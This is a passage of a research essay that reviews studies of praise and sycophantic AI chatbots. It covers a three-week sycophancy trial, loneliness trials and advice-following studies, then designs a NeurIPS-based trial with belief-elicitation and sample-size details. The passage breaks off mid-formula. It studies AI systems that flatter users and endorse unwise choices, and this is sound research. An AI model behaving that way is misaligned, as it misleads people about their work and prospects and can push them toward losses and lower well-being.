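Li and Bates, in *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, repeated the experiment in China. Across three studies of 624 children aged 10 to 12, praise for intelligence did not harm performance. In the first study, of 190 children, those praised for intelligence scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the final puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the largest difference compatible with the result, about half a standard deviation, is much smaller than 1.3. The two groups also reported enjoying the puzzles about equally after hearing that they had done poorly.

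In Li and Bates's first study, the experimenter told children who had solved fewer than five puzzles that they had solved seven. The experimenter did this in both groups, so the experiment compares two kinds of praise and can't show whether the inflated feedback made the later failure worse than accurate feedback would have.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Being Called "Incredibly Good" Is Bad for Children*, Eddie Brummelman and colleagues classified praise by its wording, counting "you're good at this" as simple and "you're incredibly good at this" as inflated. Adults gave twice as much inflated praise to children with low self-esteem as to those with high self-esteem. Any link between inflated praise and low self-esteem could therefore arise because adults try to cheer up children who already think badly of themselves.

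Brummelman and colleagues followed 120 Dutch parents and their children, aged 7 to 11, over time to see whether inflated praise or low self-esteem comes first. *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017) reports that parents' inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem in children, which is consistent with the idea that such praise sets standards children can't meet. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye* cites research that links inflated praise to narcissistic traits in children who already have high self-esteem. *The praise paradox* (2016), a review, also concludes that some kinds of praise can backfire, especially in children with low self-esteem. The same compliment may therefore discourage one person and make another more narcissistic, and the average effect could hide both.

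The 2017 study provides stronger evidence than a study that measures families only once, but parents weren't randomly assigned to inflate their praise. They may have praised more because they noticed their child starting to struggle.

Two preregistered experiments in *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* (2026) did assign praise at random. The researchers put children aged 7 to 13 in a virtual reality classroom, 212 in the first experiment and 225 in the second. After the child and a virtual classmate did equally well on a task, the teacher praised one of them, both or neither. Praise could backfire here if children think it means they were less able and had to work harder. The researchers found no sign of this in what the children said about their own ability or in their heart rate, blushing and skin responses. In the second experiment, children seemed to take praise as a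 sign that the teacher liked them.

This is good evidence against one way ordinary praise might do harm. But no failure followed the praise in these experiments, so they have little bearing on a rejected author. An adult who asks an AI about a manuscript also seems unlikely to think the AI praises only less able people.

### When encouragement improves the outcome

Inflated praise could still do more good than harm if it made people work harder and succeed more often. But in the earlier calculation with Bell's model, the good equaled the harm only if the praise doubled the author's true chance of acceptance, which would be hard to achieve.

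In their classic defense of positive illusions, *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) argued that overly positive self-evaluations, exaggerated feelings of control and unrealistic optimism are normal and seem to help people be happy and care about others. In response to Robins and Beer, Taylor said that moderate self-enhancement is useful, especially for motivating people to achieve their goals.

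Some research on students fits this view. *How expectations impact actual exam scores* (2018) describes a study of nearly 600 second-year students in Moscow. Among those with similar academic records, students who expected higher scores tended to score higher. They may have known something their records didn't show, such as how much they had studied. Bönisch, König and colleagues found that students' belief in the benefits of studying rose by about 20% as an exam approached and fell by about the same amount afterwards. People may therefore inflate this belief when they need it to keep working.

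Believing that further effort will pay off is different from believing that the work is already good. Suppose a writer thinks a month of revision would raise a draft's chance of acceptance from 15% to 40%, a gain of 25 points. If an AI persuades the writer that the draft already has a 35% chance, the expected gain shrinks to 5 points, and the month may no longer seem worthwhile. Encouragement that instead raised the writer's estimate for the revised draft ("this could be much stronger with a new ending") would make revision more attractive.

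Macías, Santero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Relative Performance Feedback Improve Academic Outcomes?*, randomised 386 students at a Spanish university. After a midterm exam, everyone received their score, and half also learned how they ranked in the class. Among students who had expected better grades than they got, those who learned their rank scored 0.67 points higher (out of 10) on the final exam than those who didn't. Learning their rank had no clear effect on students whose expectations were accurate, and the estimated effect on students who had expected worse grades than they got was −0.43 points.

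Accurate feedback therefore seems to have helped the over-optimistic students, whose position most resembles that of the flattered author. But this result isn't very secure, because the average effect for all students was 0.41 points with a full set of statistical controls, but 0.17 and not statistically significant with fewer. Macías and colleagues also cite an experiment at another Spanish university in which students worked less after learning that they ranked higher than they had thought. In a third experiment, at Arizona State University, feedback that combined rank with encouragement helped overconfident first-generation university students who took live classes. So an assistant may be able to encourage people without misleading them.

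Encouragement after a failure can also make later performance worse. In *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students*, Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues (2007) sent weekly emails with review questions to 86 students who had done poorly on their first psychology exam. One group's emails also urged them to keep their self-esteem high, and another group's urged them to take responsibility for their grades. Among the weakest students, scores in the self-esteem group fell from 57% on the first exam to 38% on the final, while scores in the other groups did not change.

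Forsyth and colleagues suggest that the emails led students to feel good about themselves whatever their results, so they made less effort. Each group had only about 15 weak students, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The emails didn't tell students that their work was good or that they would pass. But an AI system that consoles a rejected author by saying that the decision doesn't reflect their ability sends much the same message as the emails did.

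### Staking more because of the praise

Extra effort can also waste time and money. A writer may respond to rejection by spending another year on a hopeless manuscript, and people who start businesses can lose their savings.

Suppose someone is thinking of opening a shop that would earn £70,000 if it succeeded and lose £30,000 if it failed. With a chance of success p, opening it pays on average if:

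p × 70,000 > (1 − p) × 30,000

This holds when p is above 30%. If the true chance is 20% and the founder knows it, they don't open the shop. If AI praise raises their estimate to 35%, they open it, at an average loss of £10,000. Four in five such founders lose £30,000, even if none of them feels disappointed, and one in five earns £70,000 that they would have missed with calibrated feedback. Praise makes no difference to a founder who would have opened the shop anyway, or to one who still wouldn't at 35%.

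People seem to enter markets too readily when they trust their own ability. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had participants decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few profitable firms. More people entered when their ranking depended on skill than when it depended on chance, and entrants earned less as a result. Sycophantic chatbots can strengthen people's belief in their own ability. Rathje and colleagues found that they led people to rate themselves further above average, though participants in that study did not have to bet money on their ratings.

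*The role of self-esteem, optimism, deliberative thinking and self-control* reviews earlier research on optimism and financial behaviour outside the laboratory. It reports that optimists save more, work harder and are more likely to buy individual stocks. Moderate optimism was associated with prudent decisions and extreme optimism with unwise ones, although other studies found no relationship. These are correlations, and people with secure finances have good reason to be optimistic.

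How often AI praise leads people to take bigger risks is also uncertain. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which included investment choices, an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, so an AI could also talk someone out of a bad investment. The danger is probably greatest when the praise continues after the money starts to run out. A founder who has lost the first £30,000 and still believes the chance of success is 35% may borrow another £30,000 to prove it. If the true chance is 20%, the average loss on the second stake is the same as on the first.

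## What trials of AI chatbots have found about well-being

Several randomised trials have measured the well-being of chatbot users over days or weeks. None was about rejection or failure, but one varied how sycophantic the chatbot was. Together, the trials give some idea of how much chatbots can change how people feel.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to have 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no AI conversations. The results cover 1,364 people.

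All three versions ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and style. The researchers told the sycophantic version to support the user's views. Ordinary models already tend to do this, so the researchers ran the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove affirming language. This makes the neutral version closer to calibrated feedback than an ordinary assistant would be, though replies without any affirmation may have felt colder.

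The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and the sycophantic AI supported the user's reasoning. This differed from praise for a manuscript because the AI's task was not to predict a result, such as a journal's decision, that could later prove it wrong.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean higher scores with the sycophantic AI.

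| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | +0.11 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
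| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

Social satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had planned to examine this outcome, but as an exploratory one rather than a main test. They adjusted the result for comparisons between several groups, but apparently not for the number of outcomes they examined, so it needs replication. Of the four main outcomes, only the inclination to ask the AI for advice clearly differed between the two groups.

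The self-rating result is the most relevant to the second link in the chain, from praise to expectation. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.17 for the effect on how people rated themselves against the average person. Three weeks of affirmation may therefore have improved people's opinion of themselves, but probably not by much. Praise could still raise an author's hopes for one manuscript without changing how they compare themselves with other people.

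People felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the neutral one, but the trial found no lasting difference in emotional well-being between the groups.

### A higher standard for other people

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that social satisfaction drops because sycophantic AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The AI makes users feel understood with almost no effort, while friends need time, explanations and patience.

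A separate experiment with 592 people supports the first half of this account. Participants discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then predicted how discussing it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18). The experiment ended before these conversations took place, so it can't show whether participants would have found them disappointing.

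The drop in social satisfaction is weak evidence that praise makes a rejection more disappointing. It is an expectation effect, but people's experience of the AI affects their satisfaction with someone else, whereas Oliver's customers are disappointed with the product itself. Also, samples tended to produce contrast more often than descriptions did in the consumer research. Twelve conversations with an AI are samples of being understood, while "your manuscript is excellent" is a description.

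The same process could affect even an author whose book is accepted. Someone used to long, enthusiastic discussions of every chapter might find an editor's three-line acceptance email cold.

The trial's evidence for the higher standard is only partial. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. The remaining 59% was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as support for their account, but it is a lot to leave unexplained. The researchers also couldn't randomise the gap, and someone who had fallen out with a friend for reasons unrelated to the AI might report both a narrower gap and lower satisfaction.

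The AI may also have turned people against their friends by taking the user's side in arguments. The researchers tested this with 1,099 people and found that a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more. But each person had only one conversation, and resentment might take several to build up.

### Daily conversations with ordinary chatbots

Other trials varied how much people used chatbots or what they used them for. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often.

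*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that, among 12,365 participants, those assigned to daily conversations rated them as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. Users' ratings of a chatbot can therefore move in the opposite direction to their well-being.

The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and a trial this large can detect very small effects. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the trial's pre-analysis plan, calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale had a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be a change of 0.12 points. Few people would notice such a small change, though it could matter across millions of users.

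In the plan, the researchers also suggested that the conversations might help people reflect on their problems or make them ruminate, and might improve their relationships or replace them. An AI that sided with the user in conflicts could reinforce grievances, which is the possibility closest to sycophancy. In the trial's *Questionnaire*, participants rated how far the AI had taken their side, from 0 to 10. But the researchers did not vary how far the AI took sides, so a correlation between these ratings and loneliness would be hard to interpret. People with many conflicts might already be lonely, and might also describe their conflicts in ways that invite agreement.

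Using AI can affect loneliness even if people don't have personal conversations with it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used AI most often for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16). People on the longer break also spent more time socialising, and some reported asking other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. An author who shows every draft to an AI may similarly stop showing drafts to friends, which could make the author lonelier whether the AI's feedback was inflated or accurate.

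In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (coefficient 0.03). Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so that difference is about 0.04 standard deviations if the coefficient is in scale points. People who used the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text (−0.03), but the advantages of voice tended to fade with longer daily use.

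People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier and socialised less. This is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use made people better or worse off overall. The engaging voice is the closest the trial came to varying praise, but the instructions for it changed how expressive and responsive the chatbot was, not how favourably it judged anyone's work.

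A smaller trial again shows that a lift in mood may not last. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports on 296 first-semester students over two weeks. Some messaged a supportive chatbot, some another student, and some kept a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and its users felt less negative after chatting. But after two weeks, only the students who had messaged another student were less lonely.

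### Acting on an AI's advice

Praise can also do harm by leading people to take risks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often people act on a chatbot's advice. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and completed a follow-up survey two to three weeks later. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

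Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People were no less likely to follow advice when the stakes were high, with over 60% doing so. A writer might therefore act on an AI's suggestion to give up paid work. However, these figures are self-reported, and participants who want to please the researchers may exaggerate how closely they followed the advice.

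The researchers didn't vary praise, but they used a language model to score how sycophantic the AI had been. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis that split the score into parts, people who had received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. The flattery may not have been the cause, since people who are eager to act could describe their plans in ways that attract it.

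Well-being was slightly lower immediately after a conversation about a personal problem than after one about hobbies (coefficient −0.09). Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). The well-being score combined mood, symptoms of depression and anxiety, and several other questionnaires, so it could have missed an effect on only one of these.

The researchers also looked for people who got much worse. In every group, including the one that had discussed hobbies, about 6% to 8% showed a meaningful increase in symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. Some people will deteriorate in the weeks after any conversation, so an individual story of decline after talking to a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. The trial could still have missed a small increase in risk. If its nine groups were equal in size, the control group had only about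 256 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points.

Two to three weeks is also too short for many career decisions to succeed or fail. At the follow-up, participants reported whether the advice had made them feel better, but someone who had just quit a job because of it might still have been enjoying the freedom.

### An AI that knows the user

Praise from an assistant that remembers an author's earlier drafts could sound more informed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied personalisation in a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for relationship advice. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the participant's survey answers, and a third had no personal information.

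Personalisation had little effect on how people felt about themselves. Compared with the version that had no personal information, the version with memory lowered people's belief in their ability to cope by 0.09 standard deviations, and the survey version changed it by 0.00. Neither effect was statistically significant. Personalisation also did not clearly change how much people regretted what they had shared or decided during the study. The researchers did not ask about regret over any later failure.

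Repeated use mattered more. In all three groups, people rated the AI as more competent and more useful with each session, and felt closer to it. Although the trial did not test this, these changes could make later praise more persuasive, because users have more reason to believe an assistant they consider a good judge.

People in two of the groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose AI used the survey information did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI drawing on a survey seems more like a machine, so it replaces human advisers less easily. But no group went without an AI, so something other than AI use may have caused the decline in the other two.

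*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied a trait closer to warmth by comparing, over 20 sessions, AI systems that sought a relationship with the user and systems that avoided one. Akbulut and colleagues report that relationship-seeking affected users' attachment to the AI, but access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on social or emotional health. An AI can be warm without saying that a manuscript will succeed, so these results also provide little evidence about inflated assessments.

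### Expectations and failures in the trials

The table shows how much of the five-link chain the main trials covered.

| Trial | Did it vary praise? | Did it record expectations about a real outcome? | Did it record a later adverse outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Partly, by varying support for the user's views | No | No |
| Fréget and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | No | No | No |
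| Luettgau and colleagues | No, but scored flattery afterwards | No, only whether people intended to follow the advice | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | No |

Some participants must have had bad news during these trials. A person in the three-week sycophancy trial, for example, might have lost a job or failed an exam after discussing it with the AI. Without a record of such events, researchers can't separate that person's disappointment from other participants' ordinary changes in mood.

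Averaging over all participants makes even a sizeable effect on disappointed people almost impossible to detect. Suppose 5% of participants failed at something after the AI had raised their hopes, and the raised hopes lowered their well-being by an extra 0.5 standard deviations. The average for the whole group would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations (0.05 × 0.5). With about 341 people in each group, the sycophancy trial could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which would require an extra drop of 4 standard deviations among the 5%. Even a trial that could detect an average effect of 0.06 would miss an extra drop of less than 1.2 standard deviations in this subgroup.

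The lack of a difference in emotional well-being is not evidence that praise is harmless to people who later fail. Loneliness and rumination could explain the harm that Fréget and colleagues found even if no one had failed, so that harm is not evidence of disappointment.

### Plausible effect sizes

The trials are more useful for judging how much a chatbot's behaviour can change broad measures of well-being. Three weeks of sycophancy lowered social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations, and most of the other effects were smaller. It therefore seems plausible that inflated praise would lower life evaluation by an extra 0 to 0.2 standard deviations a few weeks after a rejection, or at most 0.4 points on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2 points. This range is a judgment rather than an estimate, since a rejection could make the earlier praise matter more than it did for the average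 participant.

Momentary feelings could change much more. Students' positive feelings fell sharply after unexpectedly bad chemistry grades, though the grades themselves probably caused part of the drop. The chatbot trials don't rule out a large effect of raised expectations at such a moment, because none of them included a survey timed to bad news.

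## How to measure the harm in a deployed AI system

To test whether inflated praise raises expectations and whether those expectations make failure hurt more, researchers would have to randomise the feedback an assistant gives on real work, record what each person expects, and keep surveying them for months after they learn the outcome.

### Choosing the event

The result should arrive on a known date and come from someone who never sees the AI's feedback. The machine learning conference NeurIPS fits well because it announces all its decisions together. In 2021, authors had to submit by 28 May and heard back on 28 September, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). That leaves four months to give feedback and measure feelings.

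NeurIPS authors are also willing to estimate their chances of acceptance. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that opened four days after the deadline and asked every author for the probability that their paper would be accepted. It received 9,907 answers, covering 26.7% of all author-paper pairs.

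The median answer was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8% of papers that year, and the question included the recent average of about 21%. Answers up to 35% matched the real acceptance rates quite well, but answers above 35% were unrelated to the real rates.

Most of these authors were therefore far more hopeful than the author in the running example, who would expect 15% after neutral feedback. Praise might barely raise the expectations of someone who already expects 70%, while calibrated feedback might lower them a lot. A trial with only those two groups would find a gap in expectations whether praise raised them or calibrated feedback lowered them. A third group that gets no feedback until after the decision would show whether the assistant creates false hopes or merely fails to correct them.

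Other events have different weaknesses:

| Event | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conference decision | Everyone hears on the same day | Authors can often reply to reviewers before the decision |
| Exam | Short wait, and nothing can change after the student hands in the paper | The assistant has to judge a practice essay or remembered answers |
| Job application | High stakes | Many employers never reply, so there is no dated rejection |
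| Journal submission | Closest to the running example | The decision can come on any day |

With journals, researchers would need editors to tell them when a decision goes out. If they relied on authors to report it, the most upset authors might report late or not at all, and the surveys would miss the hours right after the decision, which matter most.

Co-authors are another problem because they receive the same decision and talk to each other. The simplest solution is to randomise papers and enrol one author from each.

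### What each group receives

If the assistant's feedback is calibrated, about one in ten of the manuscripts it gives a 10% chance of acceptance should be accepted. Researchers can check this on past submissions before the trial starts.

*PaperScorer* (2026), which tries to predict decisions from a paper's content alone, explains why such feedback has to be a probability. It treats each paper as having an underlying chance of acceptance, because the committee's decision is partly random, as experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 showed. Even a perfect judge would often have to give a paper a 60% chance of acceptance, and 40% of those papers would be rejected.

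The inflated version should be as long, specific and friendly as the calibrated one. It should also leave out real weaknesses, because in the experiments on political attitudes, one-sided facts changed people's beliefs more than validation did. Before the trial, raters who don't know which version is which should confirm that the two sound equally warm.

### Feedback before or after submission

If the assistant gives its feedback after the author has submitted, the feedback can't change the manuscript, and the editors decide without knowing about it. About the same share of each group will be rejected, for the same reasons. Any later difference between the groups in how rejected authors feel comes from the feedback's psychological effects, mainly on their expectations.

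This argument is slightly weaker for conferences. *PaperScorer* describes a process in which authors answer the first reviews and revise the paper, and reviewers may then change their assessments. A praised author might argue harder, or refuse to withdraw a paper that a less hopeful author would have withdrawn. Researchers should therefore check that acceptance and withdrawal rates are similar in the two groups. Authors can also turn down paid work while they wait, so researchers need to include questions about major decisions in the surveys. People who wait only a few days for an exam result have much less opportunity to do any of this.

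If the trial gives feedback during drafting, it would show whether the praise left people worse off overall, but not why. A praised author may revise less, aim for a more selective journal or start an expensive sequel, and the result would combine the effects of all these choices.

Researchers could run both versions together, with four groups. If inflated praise lowered well-being by 1 point when it came late and 3 points when it came early, changes in effort, quality and stakes could explain the 2-point difference. Early praise also has longer to fade, though, which could affect the difference too. The difference between the two effects is also noisier than either effect alone, so detecting it would take twice as many people per group as detecting a single effect of the same size.

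### Recording expectations honestly

Researchers should ask participants for a probability before the feedback, straight after it, and on the day before the news. The difference between the first two answers shows how much the feedback changed people's expectations. The third shows how much of that change remained after the wait and any bracing for bad news. The NeurIPS question is a good model because authors were told to estimate only the chance of acceptance, which might differ from their opinion of the paper.

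People may still overstate their chances out of pride or understate them out of modesty. A scoring rule counters this by rewarding accuracy. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Rastogi and colleagues give an example in which a quarter of papers are accepted. If every author says 25%, the average score is 0.1875, and if every author says 80%, it is 0.49.

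The score rewards honesty because of a simple piece of algebra. An author who believes the chance is b but reports r should expect a score of:

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The author can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if the author honestly reports the probability they believe, and it grows as the report moves further from that belief. Someone who believes 35% has an expected squared error of 0.2275 if they report 35% and 0.35 if they report 70%.

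Paying people according to their score encourages honest answers only if they are indifferent to risk. The binarized scoring rule avoids this problem by giving people a fixed prize with a probability of 1 minus their Brier score. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule by asking students to report a probability they had just been told, so any other answer was false. Students who saw the exact payoffs gave more false answers than students who were told only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning. The first group's false answers tended towards 50%, while the second group's showed no systematic bias.

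Reporting 50% is tempting because it guarantees an author a 75% chance of the prize whatever the journal decides. An author who believes 35% and reports it honestly has only a slightly better chance, 77.25%. If everyone moved a third of the way towards 50%, true beliefs of 15% and 35% would become about 27% and 40%, and a 20-point effect of praise would look like 13 points. This bias can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women, but the gap disappeared in the version that displayed the payoffs.

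People who care about the result may also misreport their chances. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the binarized rule assumes the prize is worth the same to people in every outcome. An author who would value the prize more after a rejection has a reason to understate the chance of acceptance. Rewards can also affect the work itself if researchers ask for forecasts before it is finished, because a student who has forecast a poor grade would gain by getting one. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) notes that one earlier research team kept its rewards small for this reason.

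The prize could also distort the measurement of disappointment. After a rejection, an author who forecast a 35% chance of acceptance has an 87.75% chance of winning the prize, compared with 97.75% for one who forecast 15%. Rejected authors who had been praised would therefore miss the prize more often. Researchers should draw the winners only after the last survey.

A prize may not be needed. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule produced larger errors than a plain unpaid question and took more effort. But their participants reported probabilities that the experimenters had supplied, so pride gave them no reason to misreport. A sensible compromise is to ask a random quarter of participants the plain question and offer the rest a small prize, with one sentence telling them that honesty gives them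 the best chance of winning it.

Asking for a number may also lower people's hopes, because an author who has to type "70%" the day before the decision might reconsider. Researchers could omit the last question for a random half of each group to see whether answering it changes how people feel about the news.

### Why comparing only rejected authors can mislead

Comparing the two kinds of feedback among everyone who was rejected gives misleading results if the feedback affected who was rejected, as it well might when it comes during drafting.

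In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 authors. The journal would reject 700 of them and accept 100 whatever the assistant said. The other 200 are experienced authors who are accepted only if calibrated feedback prompts them to revise. After a rejection, the 700 average 60 on a 100-point well-being scale and the experienced authors average 70. In this example, praise has no effect on how a rejection feels.

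| | Calibrated feedback | Inflated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected authors | 700 | 900 |
| Their average well-being | 60 | 62.2 |

Praise seems to soften the rejection by 2.2 points. In fact it softened nothing and cost 200 people an acceptance.

This kind of selection is easy to find in real data. In the NeurIPS survey, 27% of the answers in the first wave concerned papers that were later accepted. In a second wave, after authors had seen their reviews, the figure was 39.8%, because some authors with bad reviews had withdrawn. Experiments have the same problem. Coppock (2019) discusses one in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from people with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of emails from people with Latino names. Comparing how friendly the replies were would leave out the officials who didn't reply, and the officials who answered one group might differ from those who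 answered the other.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warn against dropping or grouping participants by anything the treatment could have changed (*How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, 2018). In this trial, that also rules out excluding authors who didn't believe the praise, or analysing only those whose estimates rose.

The safest comparison includes everyone in each group, whether accepted or rejected. At a journal that rejects 90% of submissions, including accepted authors dilutes any measured harm only slightly. With late feedback, researchers can also compare only the rejected authors, provided that the groups' acceptance rates match.

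If the rates differ, the relevant authors are those whom the journal would have rejected after either kind of feedback. Statisticians call such a group a principal stratum, and *The estimands framework* explains the concept for clinical trials. Nobody can identify the group's members, since each author gets only one kind of feedback, but researchers can calculate limits on the effect for them. Suppose the journal rejects 88% of the calibrated group and 90% of the inflated group, and praise never turns a rejection into an acceptance. Then 2 in every 90 rejected authors in the inflated group would have been accepted after calibrated feedback. Removing the happiest 2.2% of those rejected authors gives one limit, and removing the unhappiest 2.2% gives the other. If well-being follows a bell curve, each removal shifts the average by about 0.05 standard deviations. A difference of only two points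 in rejection rates can therefore create uncertainty as large as the smallest effects worth looking for.

### What to measure

Researchers should survey people within minutes of the decision and through the rest of that day, as in the phone surveys timed to exam grades, asking how they feel right now and how disappointed they are. They should take the slower measures before the feedback, then again at one week, one month and three months.

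| Measure | What it covers | Recall period | Smallest meaningful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANAS | Ten positive and ten negative feelings, each rated 1 to 5 | "Today" or right now | About 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Disappointment | One question, 0 to 100 | Right now | Not established |
| WHO-5 | Five statements about good mood, calm and energy, scored 0 to 100 | Two weeks | 10 points |
| Life satisfaction | One question, 0 to 10 | None, as it concerns life overall | Not established |
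| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, scored 0 to 27 | Two weeks | 2 to 5 points |
| Rosenberg scale | Ten statements about self-esteem | None, as it concerns oneself in general | Not established |

The figures for the PANAS come from Anvari and Lakens, who surveyed 775 Dutch students and British adults twice, two or five days apart. They asked whether people felt more or less positive and negative than before, and compared the answers with changes in their scores. Positive scores fell 0.39 points further among people who felt a little less positive than among people who felt the same. Negative scores rose 0.33 points among people who felt a little more negative, relative to those who felt the same. Even people who reported no change scored lower the second time, by 0.18 points for positive feelings and 0.11 for negative ones. Researchers using a simple before-and-after study could mistake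 this drift for an effect of the news, but a randomised comparison would cancel it out.

Anvari and Lakens advise against copying their thresholds to other populations. The trial's researchers could set their own thresholds, including for the three measures that lack one, by adding the same question about change to each survey.

*Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, treats a 10-point change on the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's well-being index, as clinically relevant. The threshold for the PHQ-9 depends more on whom researchers ask. *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression* sets it at a fall of at least 5 points. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, asked 400 British patients whether they felt better and found a threshold of about 2 points, or 20%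 of the score for people with moderate symptoms. Patients with mild symptoms were much worse at noticing a change. Most authors probably have mild symptoms or none, so they could fail to notice a small average rise on the PHQ-9.

The WHO-5 and PHQ-9 both ask about the past two weeks, so in the one-week survey, half of that period falls before the news. *Experimental Testing of the Affective Consequences of Nostalgia* gave people the WHO-5 after an experiment and treated the score as mostly a measure of the time before it. In a study of praise, this overlap could hide the harm. If praised authors felt 3 points better than the others in the last week of waiting and 5 points worse in the week after the rejection, the score would show a loss of about 1 point. The one-month score avoids this problem and is a better main outcome. At one week, life satisfaction and the current-feelings questions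 are more informative.

All of these have to be reports of actual feelings, since people's forecasts of how a rejection would affect them are a poor substitute.

### Hope, blame and trying again

A survey every two weeks during the wait would record how hopeful and how worried people are. Without it, the trial would measure the harm from praise but not the pleasure people get from it while they wait.

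After the decision, the surveys should ask people how much they blame themselves, the reviewers, bad luck and the AI. The answers could distinguish authors who protect their self-image from authors who lose confidence in their talent. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors whether the reviews changed their opinion of their paper's scientific value. At least 30% of respondents said their opinion had improved, even among those whose papers were later rejected. Asking the same question here could test whether praise leaves authors angrier at the decision but fonder of the manuscript.

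Authors' actions are a more reliable measure of trust and willingness to try again than their stated intentions. To measure trust, researchers could let authors choose at three months whether to get feedback on their next draft from the same assistant or a different one. To measure willingness to try again, they could record the share of authors who have resubmitted by then and how likely those authors think the new submission is to succeed. A high resubmission rate isn't necessarily good, because some manuscripts should be abandoned.

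Severe reactions need a separate count, covering suicidal thoughts, emergency care and abrupt decisions such as leaving a job. Even a large trial will provide little evidence about the rarest ones. A trial would need about 4,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, and about 23,500 per group for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### How many people the trial needs

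The required size depends mostly on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) recommends deciding which effects are interesting before choosing a number. For two equal groups, a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the formula is:

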